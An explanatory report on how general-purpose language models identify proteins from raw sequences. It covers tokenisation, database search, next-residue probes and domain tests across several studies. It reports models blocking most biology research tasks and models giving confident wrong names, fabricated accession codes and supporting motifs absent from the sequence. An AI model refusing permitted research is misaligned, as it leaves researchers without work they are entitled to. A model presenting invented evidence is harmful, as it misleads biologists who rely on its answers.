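# Misidentified proteins and fabricated accession numbers when language models read biological sequences

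## What does it mean for a language model to identify a protein from its sequence?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Identifying a protein from its sequence means using that string to say what the protein resembles, what biologists call it, which organism makes it, and what it does. Biologists have done this for decades by searching databases of known sequences. People can now also paste the string into a general-purpose language model, one trained mainly on text and code, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The model replies in ordinary language and may answer without consulting a database.

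A model's answer can be correct, but it can also name the wrong protein, cite an accession number that has no record, or describe a function the model has no grounds for. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave four models a range of protein tasks and found that they stated their errors as confidently as their correct answers, so tone is little help in telling them apart.

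### Sequences and tokens

Nearly all proteins use the same twenty amino acids, each with a one-letter code, such as M for methionine, A for alanine and L for leucine. Biochemists call an amino acid within a chain a residue. Cells first build human insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, as a precursor of 110 residues. Its sequence begins MALWMRLLPL and ends LENYCN in KEGG's *Homo sapiens (human): 3630*, the insulin entry of a Japanese database of genes and pathways. Enzymes then cut the precursor down to the working hormone, two short chains called A and B with 51 residues in total.

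A gene is also a string, written in the four-letter alphabet of DNA. Three DNA letters specify one residue, so ATG GCC CTG TGG gives M, A, L, W, the first four residues of insulin. The coding sequence has 333 letters, or 110 triplets plus a stop signal. The gene on chromosome 11 is longer, at 1,425 letters according to *Evolution of the Insulin Gene* (Irwin, 2021), because it includes stretches that the cell cuts out or never translates. A model that receives raw genomic DNA therefore has to find the coding parts before it can identify the protein.

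People usually exchange sequences in FASTA format, a text format in which a description line starting with a greater-than sign comes before the letters of the sequence. For example, DrugBank, a database of medicines, stores the insulin gene with a description line that includes "Insulin (INS)". Anyone testing identification has to remove that line first, or the model can copy the answer from it.

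Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. Software called a tokeniser splits the input into these pieces and replaces each with a number. A general-purpose model's vocabulary is based on the statistics of ordinary text, so common words get their own tokens, while rare strings such as protein sequences are split into fragments. The opening of insulin might reach the model as MAL, WM, R, LL, PL (an invented split, since each tokeniser has its own). These boundaries have no biological meaning, and changing one residue may shift the boundaries around it.

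A protein language model, trained only or mainly on amino-acid sequences, usually avoids this. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Protein Large Language Models*, describe its input as a list $[x_1, \dots, x_L]$ with one token for each of the protein's $L$ residues. The model typically learns by predicting hidden or upcoming residues across millions of sequences. If it is trained on sequences alone, the word "insulin" never appears in its training data, so it needs an added component to name a protein. A general-purpose model learns from text about insulin, which probably includes database pages that give the protein's name and sequence together, though outsiders cannot check which pages.

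### How biologists identify a sequence

To identify an unknown sequence, a biologist looks for known ones that resemble it. The standard program is BLAST (basic local alignment search tool), which compares the unknown sequence, called the query, with a database. It finds short runs of letters that the query and a database sequence share or nearly share, and extends each run into a longer alignment. It then scores the alignment, adding points for matches and for swaps between chemically similar residues, and subtracting points for unlikely swaps and gaps.

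Biologists judge a hit mainly by two numbers. The first, percent identity, is the share of aligned positions that hold the same residue. The green monkey's insulin precursor (*P30407 · INS_CHLAE* in UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences) differs from the human one at 3 of 110 positions, so the two are 97% identical. Identity falls as species grow more distant, even though the protein is still insulin. *Characterization of Insulin and Glucagon Genes and Their Producing Endocrine Cells* compares the pygmy sperm whale's precursor with those of other species and reports 87.3% identity with human, 79.1% with mouse, 62.8% with chicken and 43.1% with zebrafish.

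Identity can mislead when the aligned stretch is short, because a few letters may match by luck. The E-value allows for that. It is the number of hits scoring at least this well that a search would return by chance. For a query of $m$ residues and a database of $n$ residues,

$$E = mn \cdot 2^{-S},$$

where $S$ is the alignment's score in bits. Take insulin's 110 residues and a database of 200 million. At 30 bits $E$ is about 20, so chance alone would produce some twenty such hits and the match means nothing. At 50 bits $E$ is about 0.00002, and few biologists would doubt that the two proteins share an ancestor.

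Proteins that share an ancestor and are alike in sequence form a protein family. Old families contain members with so few residues in common that a pairwise search misses the connection. Profile methods pool the evidence from many members. Xiao and colleagues explain that Pfam, a database of families and domains, represents each family by an alignment and a profile hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model is a statistical model of which residues tend to appear at each position and where insertions and deletions occur. For insulin, the six cysteines that hold the molecule together matter far more than most other positions. Irwin points to insulins in fish, bats and viruses that have lost the sites where the precursor is usually cut but still have the cysteines.

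Many Pfam entries cover only a domain, a stretch of a protein that folds and evolves as a unit. One protein can contain several domains from different families. Pfam labels many families DUF, for "domain of unknown function", because nobody knows what their members do. Correctly placing a sequence in one of these families, such as DUF3119, therefore doesn't show what the protein does in the cell.

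Researchers judge a model's answer against these searches and the databases behind them, and the databases contain errors. UniProt includes Swiss-Prot, which curators check by hand, and TrEMBL, which software annotates. Mungall and Joachimiak found a small membrane protein of the DUF3119 family that its submitter had entered in UniProt as "Glycerol dehydrogenase", a name they consider implausible. Curated names can also conflict with experiments. Swiss-Prot names the plant protein RLK902 an inactive kinase (a kinase is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups), but in a published assay its purified kinase domain attached phosphate to itself. All four models in the study called it inactive, which was correct when scored against the database name.

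### One answer, five claims

A model given the 110-letter sequence of human insulin might reply that the protein is human insulin, a member of the insulin family with UniProt accession P01308, and a hormone that lowers blood glucose. This reply makes five claims, about the protein's family, name, organism, accession and function, and the model can get some right and others wrong.

The family is the easiest to identify because all its members share a pattern. A model that recognizes only the family can still misidentify the protein, which here means giving a sequence the wrong name or family. Irwin counts nine other human genes whose products resemble insulin: two insulin-like growth factors, four insulin-like factors and three relaxins. A model that labels the insulin sequence as insulin-like growth factor 1 has identified the family correctly but not the protein.

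A protein's name and its organism are also separate facts. Protein Ontology's *preproinsulin (human)* lists P01308 under two parents, one for the protein and one for proteins of *Homo sapiens*. The sequence does not always identify the organism. Green monkey and human insulin have identical A and B chains, so the finished hormone cannot distinguish the two species. Pig insulin has the same A chain as human insulin and a B chain that differs by one residue, according to *A Fresh Look at Islet Isolation from Rabbit Pancreases*. The full precursor differs between human and green monkey, but SWISS-MODEL's *P30407 (INS_CHLAE) Chlorocebus aethiops (Green monkey) (Cercopithecus aethiops)* lists the same 110-residue sequence under six accessions, for six kinds of monkey, so a model that picks one of them from the sequence alone is guessing.

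An accession is the code a database assigns to identify one record, so a model cannot derive it by reasoning about biology. A protein can have more than one correct accession. For example, KEGG links human insulin to two UniProt records, P01308 and I3WAC9, and to further codes in other databases. A wrong accession is either misassigned, meaning that it is a real code for a different gene, protein or family, or fabricated, meaning that it has the correct format but matches no record. Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, found both errors when asking free chatbots for the Ensembl codes of human genes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the code of CD151 when asked for TSPAN16, and ChatGPT gave a nonexistent code for ANKS6. Forero gave the chatbots gene names rather than sequences, so these results are not evidence of how well they read sequences.

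Finally, even a correct name does not guarantee a protein's function. Guinea pig insulin is insulin by descent, but Irwin reports that it acts more as a growth factor than as a metabolic hormone. Cone snails use more distantly related insulin-like molecules as toxins. Databases deal with this by recording the evidence for each function. For insulin, NCBI, the US centre that maintains many of the public sequence databases, cites a direct assay for receptor binding, and evidence from a mutant and a curator's inference for hormone activity. Language models normally describe a protein's function without indicating what kind of evidence supports it.

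A single answer can also be right at one level and wrong at another. Mungall and Joachimiak gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon the sequence of ASPRV1, a human enzyme that cuts other proteins. The model named the right family, the aspartic proteases, but then called the protein DDI2, a different member of that family, and described what DDI2 acts on. The answer would count as correct if scored only on family, but a biologist who planned an experiment around it would be studying the wrong protein.

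### Recall, family inference and guessing

A language model can name a protein correctly through recall, family inference or a guess. In recall, the model memorized the protein's sequence and name together during training. In family inference, the protein was not in the training data, but the model learned the patterns of its relatives. Recognition includes both recall and family inference. In a guess, the model produces a plausible name that nothing in the order of the residues supports.

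For a well-known protein, the answer alone rarely shows whether the model recalled the protein or inferred its identity from the sequence. Mungall and Joachimiak included 20 proteins that Swiss-Prot names inactive kinases, partly to test whether models notice that a protein has an enzyme's fold but not its activity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each called 18 of them inactive, and Neon called 19 inactive. But the protein name that the model gave already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase" in 17 of the 18 answers from each Claude model and in all 19 from Neon. Mungall and Joachimiak concluded that the set mostly measures recall of the database entry.

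It is more useful to define the three by what each predicts when the input changes.

| | Famous protein | New protein from a known family | Shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct name | Fails | Fails |
| Family inference | Correct family, name less certain | Correct family | Fails |
| Guessing | Plausible name, right only by luck | The same | The same |

"New" means published after the model's training ended. A shuffled copy has the same residues in random order. Shuffled insulin still contains 20 leucines and six cysteines, but it has lost the biological information carried by their order. The FASTA software package, which gave the file format its name, already included a shuffling program in the 1980s for judging whether a match was significant.

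None of these tests is as clear-cut as it looks in the table, and newness is the hardest to guarantee. Mungall and Joachimiak used proteins whose three-dimensional structures appeared from August 2026 onwards, but they could not establish when any model's training ended, and most of the sequences were already public. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that a domain of the plant protein AtDUC1 was an enzyme that removes the small protein ubiquitin from other proteins. However, a preprint had described the family as having this function in December 2025, eight months before the structure came out. The model may have inferred the function or learned it from the preprint.

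A model that had memorised only human insulin could name the insulin of a newly sequenced monkey, because the two sequences are nearly the same. Whether to call that recall or family inference is partly a matter of taste, but percent identity at least measures how similar the sequences are. A test on new proteins therefore needs an identity cut-off as well as a date. Mungall and Joachimiak set theirs at 30%. For 12 of their proteins, the public archive of structures held nothing that similar before June 2026. This excluded close relatives with known structures, but not close relatives known only as sequences, or distant relatives of any kind.

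If a model names a protein for the real sequence but not for the shuffled copy, it is responding to the order of the residues, but the name may still have no support. A model could tell natural sequences from noise and still invent a name for every natural sequence it failed to recognise. Some answers also remain correct after shuffling, so the control can count a correct answer as an error. Mungall and Joachimiak note that a shuffled sequence may still contain a water-repelling stretch, so a model that predicts a membrane-spanning segment there is not necessarily wrong.

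As a finer test, they also changed one residue that an enzyme needs for its activity. A model that relies only on a stored name should still call the enzyme active, while a model that uses the residues should not. A model could still pass this test by recall if it recognised the original enzyme and had memorised which residues it depends on.

These labels apply more to individual claims than to whole answers. In the ASPRV1 case, the model probably inferred or recalled the correct family, but it seems to have guessed the name DDI2 from within that family.

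### Confabulation and hallucination

Most writers on language models call an unsupported statement a "hallucination", as do Mungall and Joachimiak. Forero prefers "confabulation" and cites two arguments for it. Smith and colleagues argued in 2023 that "hallucination" implies sensory perception and consciousness. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues wanted a term that separates these errors from those with other causes, such as training on false data.

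The second argument matters more for proteins. If a model called that DUF3119 membrane protein a glycerol dehydrogenase because it had learned the UniProt entry, it would be recalling somebody else's mistake. (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did not repeat the name.) If it produced the same name without having learned such an entry, it would be confabulating, which means making a specific claim without the information to support it. Correcting the database helps with the recalled mistake, but a model that would otherwise confabulate needs to abstain, which means declining to identify the sequence.

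Biologists have another reason to be careful with the word "hallucination", because in protein design it means generating new proteins on purpose. Costello and Garcia Martin (2019), in *How to Hallucinate Functional Proteins*, trained the model BioSeqVAE on Swiss-Prot to generate new sequences likely to fold and function. Laboratories can then make and test these proteins. Designed proteins can also lead language models to confabulate. When Mungall and Joachimiak presented a designed protein-cutting enzyme, both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 mistook it for a natural bacterial surface protein with no catalytic activity.

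## Can general-purpose models read protein sequences at all?

To recall a protein or infer its family from a sequence, a model must be able to use the order of the residues. In autumn 2025, the evidence suggested that language models got very little from it. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Lost in Tokenization* that a raw sequence mostly acts as noise for these models. They recommended running the usual database searches first and giving the model the results in words.

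The researchers tested six models. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are general-purpose models, while Intern-S1, Evolla and NatureLM have extra training or components for scientific data. The questions asked what a protein does, which pathway it belongs to and where in the cell it is found, and the correct answers came from database entries. Each model received the sequence alone, a "context" alone, or both. The context contained Pfam descriptions of the known domains found in the sequence and the functional terms attached to its closest relative in a BLAST search of Swiss-Prot. DeepSeek-V3 graded every answer from 0 to 100.

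| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and context | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Evolla | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| NatureLM | 6.8 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

Adding the sequence to the context lowered the score for four of the six models, by between 0.2 and 3.5 points, and slightly raised it for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5, although Zhuang and colleagues write that it consistently lowers the score. Differences this small suggest that a model with a good context mostly ignores the sequence rather than being confused by it.

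The scores behind the sequence-only averages also vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6 on location and 10.4 on function. A cell has a limited number of compartments, so a model can probably do well on location by naming a common one. The study had no control with shuffled sequences, so it is unknown how many of Gemini's 41 points depend on the order of the residues. The three general-purpose models scored between 10 and 20 on function, where a lucky guess is less likely.

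Given only the sequence of one protein (UniProt accession A6LHQ9), the model answered that it was "very likely" a module that binds chitin, the tough material in insect shells and fungal walls, and scored 0. The protein is a putative part of the tip of bacterial fimbriae, the hair-like filaments bacteria use to stick to surfaces. The model scored 95 with both context and sequence, and 100 with context alone, though one of the Pfam descriptions in the context already mentioned a "putative fimbrium tip subunit".

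To support this answer, the model listed four short patterns, DGDG, NGAN, TGS and QGN, as hallmarks of the chitin-binding family, but none of them occurs in the sequence. It also cited several cysteines as probably bonded to each other. The sequence has only two, and one is in the leader that the answer itself identified as a signal peptide, which cells normally cut off. The model also dropped two letters when it copied out that leader. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that it misread chance patterns in the tokens, but that would not explain why it listed patterns that are absent from the sequence. The model may instead have settled on a family first and then listed features its members ought to have.

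### Is tokenisation to blame?

Zhuang and colleagues' proposed explanation starts with motifs, short patterns of residues that proteins with the same job tend to share. Many kinases, for example, have the letters HRD at their active site. If a tokeniser cuts the sequence into single letters, HRD reaches the model as three separate symbols, and the model has to learn from data that they belong together. Zhuang and colleagues consider this inefficient and think what the model learns this way generalises badly. General-purpose tokenisers may instead cut the same motif differently in two proteins.

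Some developers avoid the problem by attaching a protein language model as a separate reader. Evolla uses one called SaProt, and an alignment module converts SaProt's output into a form the language model can use. The researchers measured how well related proteins grouped together at each stage, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with their true clusters and 0 is chance. The score was 0.945 after SaProt, 0.916 after the alignment module and 0.809 at the final output. They also changed between one and four residues of a protein. SaProt's output shifted clearly, but the alignment module's outputs for the original and the mutant were almost identical. This is direct evidence that Evolla loses detail after SaProt reads the protein. It does not apply to a model such as GPT-5, which takes the letters as text and has no alignment module.

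Splitting a sequence into single letters does not by itself stop a model from learning motifs, since protein language models usually take one residue per token too and learn motifs well. A model that had seen few sequences in training would produce the same low scores whatever its tokeniser. Zhuang and colleagues varied the prompts but not the tokenisers or the training data, so either could explain their results.

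They found a similar pattern with DNA. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B had to predict a disease from a normal gene sequence, a mutated copy and a description of the pathway involved. Both models did best with the description alone and worst with the DNA alone. Here too the description narrows down the answer considerably, while with only the DNA, the model has to find the mutation and work out its consequences.

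### Predicting the next residue

A model can fail at any of the several steps needed to answer a question about a protein's function. Tu (2026), working with Leo Tianlai Chen, isolated one step in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* by giving models the beginning of a protein and asking which amino acid comes next.

General-purpose models had by then begun to do well at ranking protein variants, which means predicting which residue changes damage a protein. Tu wanted to know whether they had learned this from sequence databases or from what people write about proteins. Variant ranking does not easily distinguish between these sources, because a model can partly succeed using textbook chemistry, for instance by giving a low rank to a variant that puts a charged residue in a protein's water-repelling core.

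Famous proteins are also a poor test of whether a model can read sequences. Biologists use green fluorescent protein (GFP), which comes from a jellyfish, as a glowing label in experiments. Many papers print its sequence, and Tu notes that most frontier models can recite it. A model that continues GFP correctly may have memorised the sequence as text without learning anything that applies to other proteins.

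The test therefore used 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea that almost nobody has written about. They came from 167 DUF families, none with a solved structure or more than three papers, and no protein had a relative in UniProt at 90% identity or above. Tu cut each protein at five points, asked for the next ten residues and scored the first. One fragment ends in AIPEVAWSV, for example, and the next residue is E. Every question had a twin built from a shuffled copy of the same protein, which makes 6,680 questions according to Toolome's *LLM-bioseq-probe*, a directory entry for the test. The score is the gap between the two conditions, averaged over the families:

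$$\Delta = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left(a_f^{\text{real}} - a_f^{\text{shuffled}}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the number of families, and $a_f$ is the share of correct first residues in family $f$. A model that used only the fact that leucine is common would score equally well on real and shuffled proteins, so its gap would be about zero.

Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the right residue 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 34.9% and 7.5%, a gap of 27.4 points. Among older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had gaps of less than two points, and the four from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1 had gaps of 7.7 to 14.9. The five GPT models, two Gemini models and seven open-weight models that Tu tested had gaps of zero to 2.9 points. Tu also had some of these models continue the raw text of a FASTA file, which is closer to how developers train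 them than a chat prompt is, but this made no real difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies. It scored about 10 on function in Zhuang and colleagues' study and had a gap of 1.1 points in Tu's test, so two very different methods indicate that this model gets little from a raw sequence. The general claim in *Lost in Tokenization* has held up less well, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also received the residues as text and could still extract information from them.

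Scores from protein language models help show how large the gaps are. Tu ran nine versions of the test on these models, eight of them with only the residues before the cut. ProGen3-3B scored highest of the eight, with 32.5 points, followed by ProtGPT3-10B with 27.7, level with Opus 5.5. Both protein models read from left to right, as the task requires. The ESM models learn to predict a hidden residue from the residues on both sides, so the task puts them at a disadvantage, and ESM-2 scored only 7.0. When Tu showed ESM-2 both sides of the cut, it scored 34.6, still less than Fable 5.2 scored from one side.

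The Claude models also did better on larger families. Tu added 90 small families, some with as few as 20 known proteins, and found that the gap grew with family size for the latest Claude models, much as it did for ProGen3 and ProtGPT3. Larger families provide more examples of which residues can occur at each position. If the models had only memorised individual entries, family size should have mattered much less.

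In a later addition to the study, Tu and Chen collected 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no earlier relative at 50% identity or above. They report that the latest Claude models still predict them. If training ended before August, which is not certain, the models cannot have memorised these proteins and must have used what they had learned from more distant relatives.

All these figures are for proteins. Toolome lists the test as covering DNA as well, but a model that succeeds with amino acids might not succeed with DNA. Several DNA triplets can specify the same amino acid, so a model that knew the protein sequence perfectly would still have to guess many DNA letters.

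### A partial replication

Mungall and Joachimiak repeated the test on 68 of the 167 families. They used one protein from each family and two of its cut points, which gave 136 real questions, and they left Tu's prompt unchanged. "Effort" in their results is a setting that influences how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Gap in points (95% interval) | Real | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
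| Fable 5.2, low | 17.6 (9.6 to 26.5) | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Fable 5.2, high | 29.4 (18.4 to 40.4) | 41.2% | 11.8% |
| Opus 5.5, low | 7.4 (−1.5 to 16.2) | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 11.8 (3.7 to 20.6) | 19.1% | 7.4% |
| Opus 4.6, low | −2.2 (−7.4 to 2.9) | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | −1.5 (−8.1 to 5.1) | 8.8% | 10.4% |

The advantage on real sequences persisted for Fable 5.2 at both settings and for Opus 5.5 at high effort, but it was much smaller than in the original. On the same questions in Tu's runs, Fable 5.2 had scored 58.8% and Opus 5.5 about 40%.

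Mungall and Joachimiak suspect that two differences in how they called the models lowered their figures, though they tested neither. The first is that they sampled the answers, whereas Tu asked for the most likely one wherever a model allowed it. A model that gives the correct residue a probability of 60% is always right if it returns its most likely answer, but is right only 60% of the time if it samples. The second is that the software that passed on their questions added thousands of tokens of its own text. Either effect would mean that the lower figures underestimate the models' ability.

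The effect of reasoning is less clear. Fable 5.2 was 16 points more accurate on real sequences at high effort than at low effort, yet in Tu's runs the answers without reasoning were as accurate as those with it. Which questions the model reasons about may be part of the explanation. At low effort, Fable 5.2 reasoned about only 38 of the 136 real questions and got 57.9% of those right, against 12.2% of the others. At high effort, it reasoned about all 136 and got 41.2% right. The questions it reasoned about at low effort were therefore probably easier, and Mungall and Joachimiak think it reasons when it recognises something. On shuffled proteins it reasoned 15 times and was wrong every time, so reasoning is at best a rough sign of recognition.

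The null result for Opus 4.6 is stronger than the one for Neon. Tu's much larger test found a gap of only 0.9 points for Opus 4.6, which agrees with Mungall and Joachimiak's result. Tu did not test Neon, and Mungall and Joachimiak ran it only at low effort, in a set-up that seems to have lowered every score they could compare. Neon's interval is compatible with a real advantage of up to five points.

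### Did Anthropic train Claude on protein sequences?

The title of Tu's paper gives one answer. Mungall and Joachimiak write that they have no information about how these models were trained and draw no conclusion about it. The scores rule out several other explanations, at least for Fable 5.2.

Shuffling a protein preserves its composition but breaks up the repeats and water-repelling stretches found in real proteins. A model with a general feel for proteins could exploit those features without knowing any family. Mungall and Joachimiak therefore also reversed the sequences, which preserves repeats and stretches but turns every motif back to front. At low effort, Fable 5.2 scored 8.8% on reversed proteins, close to its 7.4% on shuffled ones. Simple rules such as repeating the last residue scored 7 to 10% on real, shuffled and reversed proteins alike. The result for Opus 5.5 is less clear,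 since its 12.5% on reversed proteins fell between its scores on real and shuffled ones.

Scientific papers are an unlikely source of this ability, because these families have at most three, and Tu found the same ability with families that have none. A model could also do well by looking the proteins up in a database. For most of their Claude runs, Mungall and Joachimiak cannot rule out that some calls had extra tools attached, but those runs scored lower than Tu's, and successful searches would have made them score higher.

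Anthropic's safeguards could also have distorted the results. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic answers with Opus 5 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5 had a gap of only 9.6 points in Tu's test, so these substitutions would have lowered Fable's score. They also seem to have been rare in the replication. Across all of Mungall and Joachimiak's tests, 6 of 2,854 calls listed a second model, and none of the six was a next-residue question to Fable.

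A model that can predict half the residues in protein families nobody writes about has very likely seen a great many protein sequences. "At scale" seems fair in that sense, since Fable 5.2 outperformed models trained only on protein sequences. The scores do not show which database the sequences came from, how many there were, or whether Anthropic added them on purpose. Public web pages contain many sequences, so a company that stopped filtering long strings of capital letters out of its training text would include them without intending to teach biology. Still, a deliberate change seems more likely, because the ability appeared suddenly between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and was absent from every rival model tested.

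Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or denied it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the document Anthropic published with the two models, thezvi found no meaningful differences between the document's training summary and earlier ones. Two months before the release, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) attributed Claude's success in designing new proteins to its skill in running other people's specialised models. Neither source shows where Claude's knowledge of sequences comes from.

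The near-zero scores of the GPT models should also be interpreted cautiously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that use only reasoning and code to design proteins and rank variants, on many tasks about as well as specialised models. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a small protein attached to its target, but not the small protein's sequence, and had to write a new sequence for it. Laboratory tests confirmed binding for 123 of the new proteins. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that 38 of them shared only 30 to 50% of their residues with the original.

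Yet the two GPT-6.2 models in Tu's test had gaps of 1.1 and 2.4 points. Differences between the tasks could explain this. OpenAI's models were given a structure, time to reason and the ability to write code, while Tu's were given the preceding residues and as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Many sequences can also fit a given shape, whereas a next-residue question has one right answer, which is partly an accident of evolution. A low score in Tu's test is therefore evidence that a model lacks the statistics of obscure protein families, but much weaker evidence that it knows nothing about proteins. OpenAI has not disclosed its biological training data either. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, an account of coverage in *Nature*, mentions scientists who suspect that some of the results reproduce that data.

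### From residues to names

A model that predicts residues well may still be unable to name the protein. In the notation of probability, the two tasks are

$$P(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{name} \mid x_1, \dots, x_L),$$

where $x_i$ is the residue at position $i$ and $L$ is the length of the protein. Sequences alone are enough to learn the first, while the second also takes names paired with sequences. If Anthropic's training data contained mostly bare sequences, Claude could have learned what usually follows AIPEVAWSV in a family without learning what anyone calls that family.

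The name of a DUF family is often just an arbitrary code, such as DUF3119, which a model can't infer from the sequence even if it predicts residues well. For instance, Opus 5.5 predicted residues in DUF families as well as ProtGPT3-10B did, but when Mungall and Joachimiak gave it 15 proteins from Tu's set, it named the exact family for only three.

A model can also name a protein's family without being able to predict its sequence. Neon showed no advantage in the next-residue test but still named a correct Pfam family for 20 of 45 more ordinary proteins. A few characteristic residues may be enough to identify a family. Textbooks describe the HRD motif of kinases, so a model could recognize a kinase by its motifs yet fail to predict the next residue in the less constrained stretches between them. Mungall and Joachimiak do not conclude that separate mechanisms are at work, because Neon's null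 result is weak evidence. But models show one ability without the other often enough that a probe that detects familiar residues inside a model could miss whether the model can name the protein.

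## What do models answer when they do not know the protein?

A model that cannot identify a protein can decline to name it, give only a broad family, or give a specific answer that is wrong. A refusal does little harm, but a wrong name can misdirect months of a biologist's work. Most of the direct evidence comes from two tests that Mungall and Joachimiak ran in November 2026. In one, models had to find the domains in 60 proteins and in shuffled copies of them. In the other, they had to work out what 12 proteins do from sequence alone, soon after laboratories released their structures.

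### How the study worked

Mungall and Joachimiak tested four models from two companies. They treat Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon as frontier models, and include the older Claude Opus 4.6 for contrast. All four received the same sequences and prompts. Each model answered each question once per run, so a second run could give somewhat different scores.

Mungall and Joachimiak supplied no tools and no system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question). They sent Neon's questions directly to Google's programming interface, which added no tools. They sent the Claude questions through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds text of its own. When they measured this a day later, the program had expanded a one-sentence prompt to 5,851 tokens. It had expanded one protein question to Fable 5.2 to 97,813 tokens, most likely because it had attached tools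 that connect the account to outside services. They do not know whether that also happened in the scored runs, and all the domain and function results for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were collected through this program. The high-effort runs of Opus 4.6 used stricter settings that kept such tools out.

If Claude had looked proteins up, its scores would be too high. A result that Neon shares with the two newer Claude models is therefore more reliable than one found only in Claude.

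The models also did different amounts of reasoning, because each company defines its own effort levels. In the function test, Neon at medium effort used a median of about 17,900 reasoning tokens per answer, while Fable 5.2 at high effort used about 3,000 and Opus 5.5 about 1,300. The results are better for studying the kinds of errors that models make than for ranking the models.

### Domains in real and shuffled proteins

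For the domain test, Mungall and Joachimiak took 45 bacterial and archaeal proteins from the uncurated part of UniProt, each with at least one known Pfam domain, and added 15 of the obscure DUF proteins from Tu's test. The models had to name each Pfam domain, give its start and end, and mark any membrane-spanning helices and signal peptides. The models then did the same for a shuffled copy of each protein.

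| Model and effort | Ordinary proteins with a correct family (of 45) | DUF proteins with a correct family (of 15) | Shuffled copies given a domain (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 7 | 0 | 28 |

The three frontier models also located the domains well. When they named the right family for an ordinary protein, the overlap between the stretch they marked and the reference stretch was 80 to 85% of the total length the two covered. A model with only a vague impression of the protein would be unlikely to place the boundaries so accurately.

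Fable 5.2 correctly identified eight DUF families and 39 ordinary ones. The DUF answers are harder to explain because DUF numbers are arbitrary, so the model must have learned which sequences go with which number, unless one of the attached tools supplied the number.

The shuffled copies show that the frontier models do not assign a domain to every string of amino acids. The models did predict a membrane-spanning helix in 12 to 15 of the 60 copies, which can be reasonable even for a shuffled protein. This control does not show whether a model also avoids assigning domains to real proteins it does not recognise.

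The study's counts give a rough answer. If a model found no correct family for a protein, it named either a wrong domain or none. Subtracting the number of wrong domains from the number of missed proteins therefore gives the minimum number of proteins the model left blank.

| Model | Real proteins with no correct family (of 60) | Wrong domains predicted | Missed proteins left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
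| Fable 5.2 | 13 | 8 | at least 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 | 6 | at least 16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 40 | 5 | at least 35 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 53 | 31 | at least 22 |

"Wrong" here refers to the Pfam accession, and some of the wrong domains may belong to proteins where the model also found a correct one. Even so, Neon clearly gave no answer for most of the proteins it missed. Fable 5.2 missed far fewer, but it may have given a wrong family for as many as eight of the 13 it missed. One was a DUF968 protein that it placed in another family. A more capable model makes fewer errors overall, but users cannot assume that it declines to answer more often when it does not know the protein.

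### Why more effort made Opus 4.6 worse

Mungall and Joachimiak ran Opus 4.6 once at low effort and once at high effort. At low effort, it named a correct family for 5 of the 45 ordinary proteins and reported a domain in 5 of the 60 shuffled copies. At high effort, it named a correct family for 7 ordinary proteins and reported a domain in 28 shuffled copies. The two extra correct families could easily be due to chance, but the increase in invented domains is too large for that.

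The study does not establish the cause, but the way short motifs behave suggests one. Many families have a characteristic pattern of only a few residues, and any such pattern will sometimes turn up by chance. Suppose a model checks a sequence for 50 motifs, each with a 1% chance of appearing in a random string. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

so about four in ten shuffled proteins would seem to contain something. A longer search produces more of these coincidences. Opus 4.6 searched for a long time, with a median of about 14,200 reasoning tokens per protein in this test, some twenty times as many as Fable 5.2.

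A biologist, or a model that knew the family well, would dismiss most such matches because the rest of the sequence does not fit. Opus 4.6 had little knowledge to check them against, since it showed almost no advantage on real sequences in Tu's next-residue test. Extra reasoning would then give it more candidate families without helping it reject the wrong ones. Consistent with this, only 9 of the 40 domains it predicted on real proteins had the right accession.

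At high effort, Opus 4.6 still found all nine signal peptides and 67 of the 74 membrane-spanning helices. Both features depend heavily on runs of water-repelling residues, which a model can spot without knowing the protein's family.

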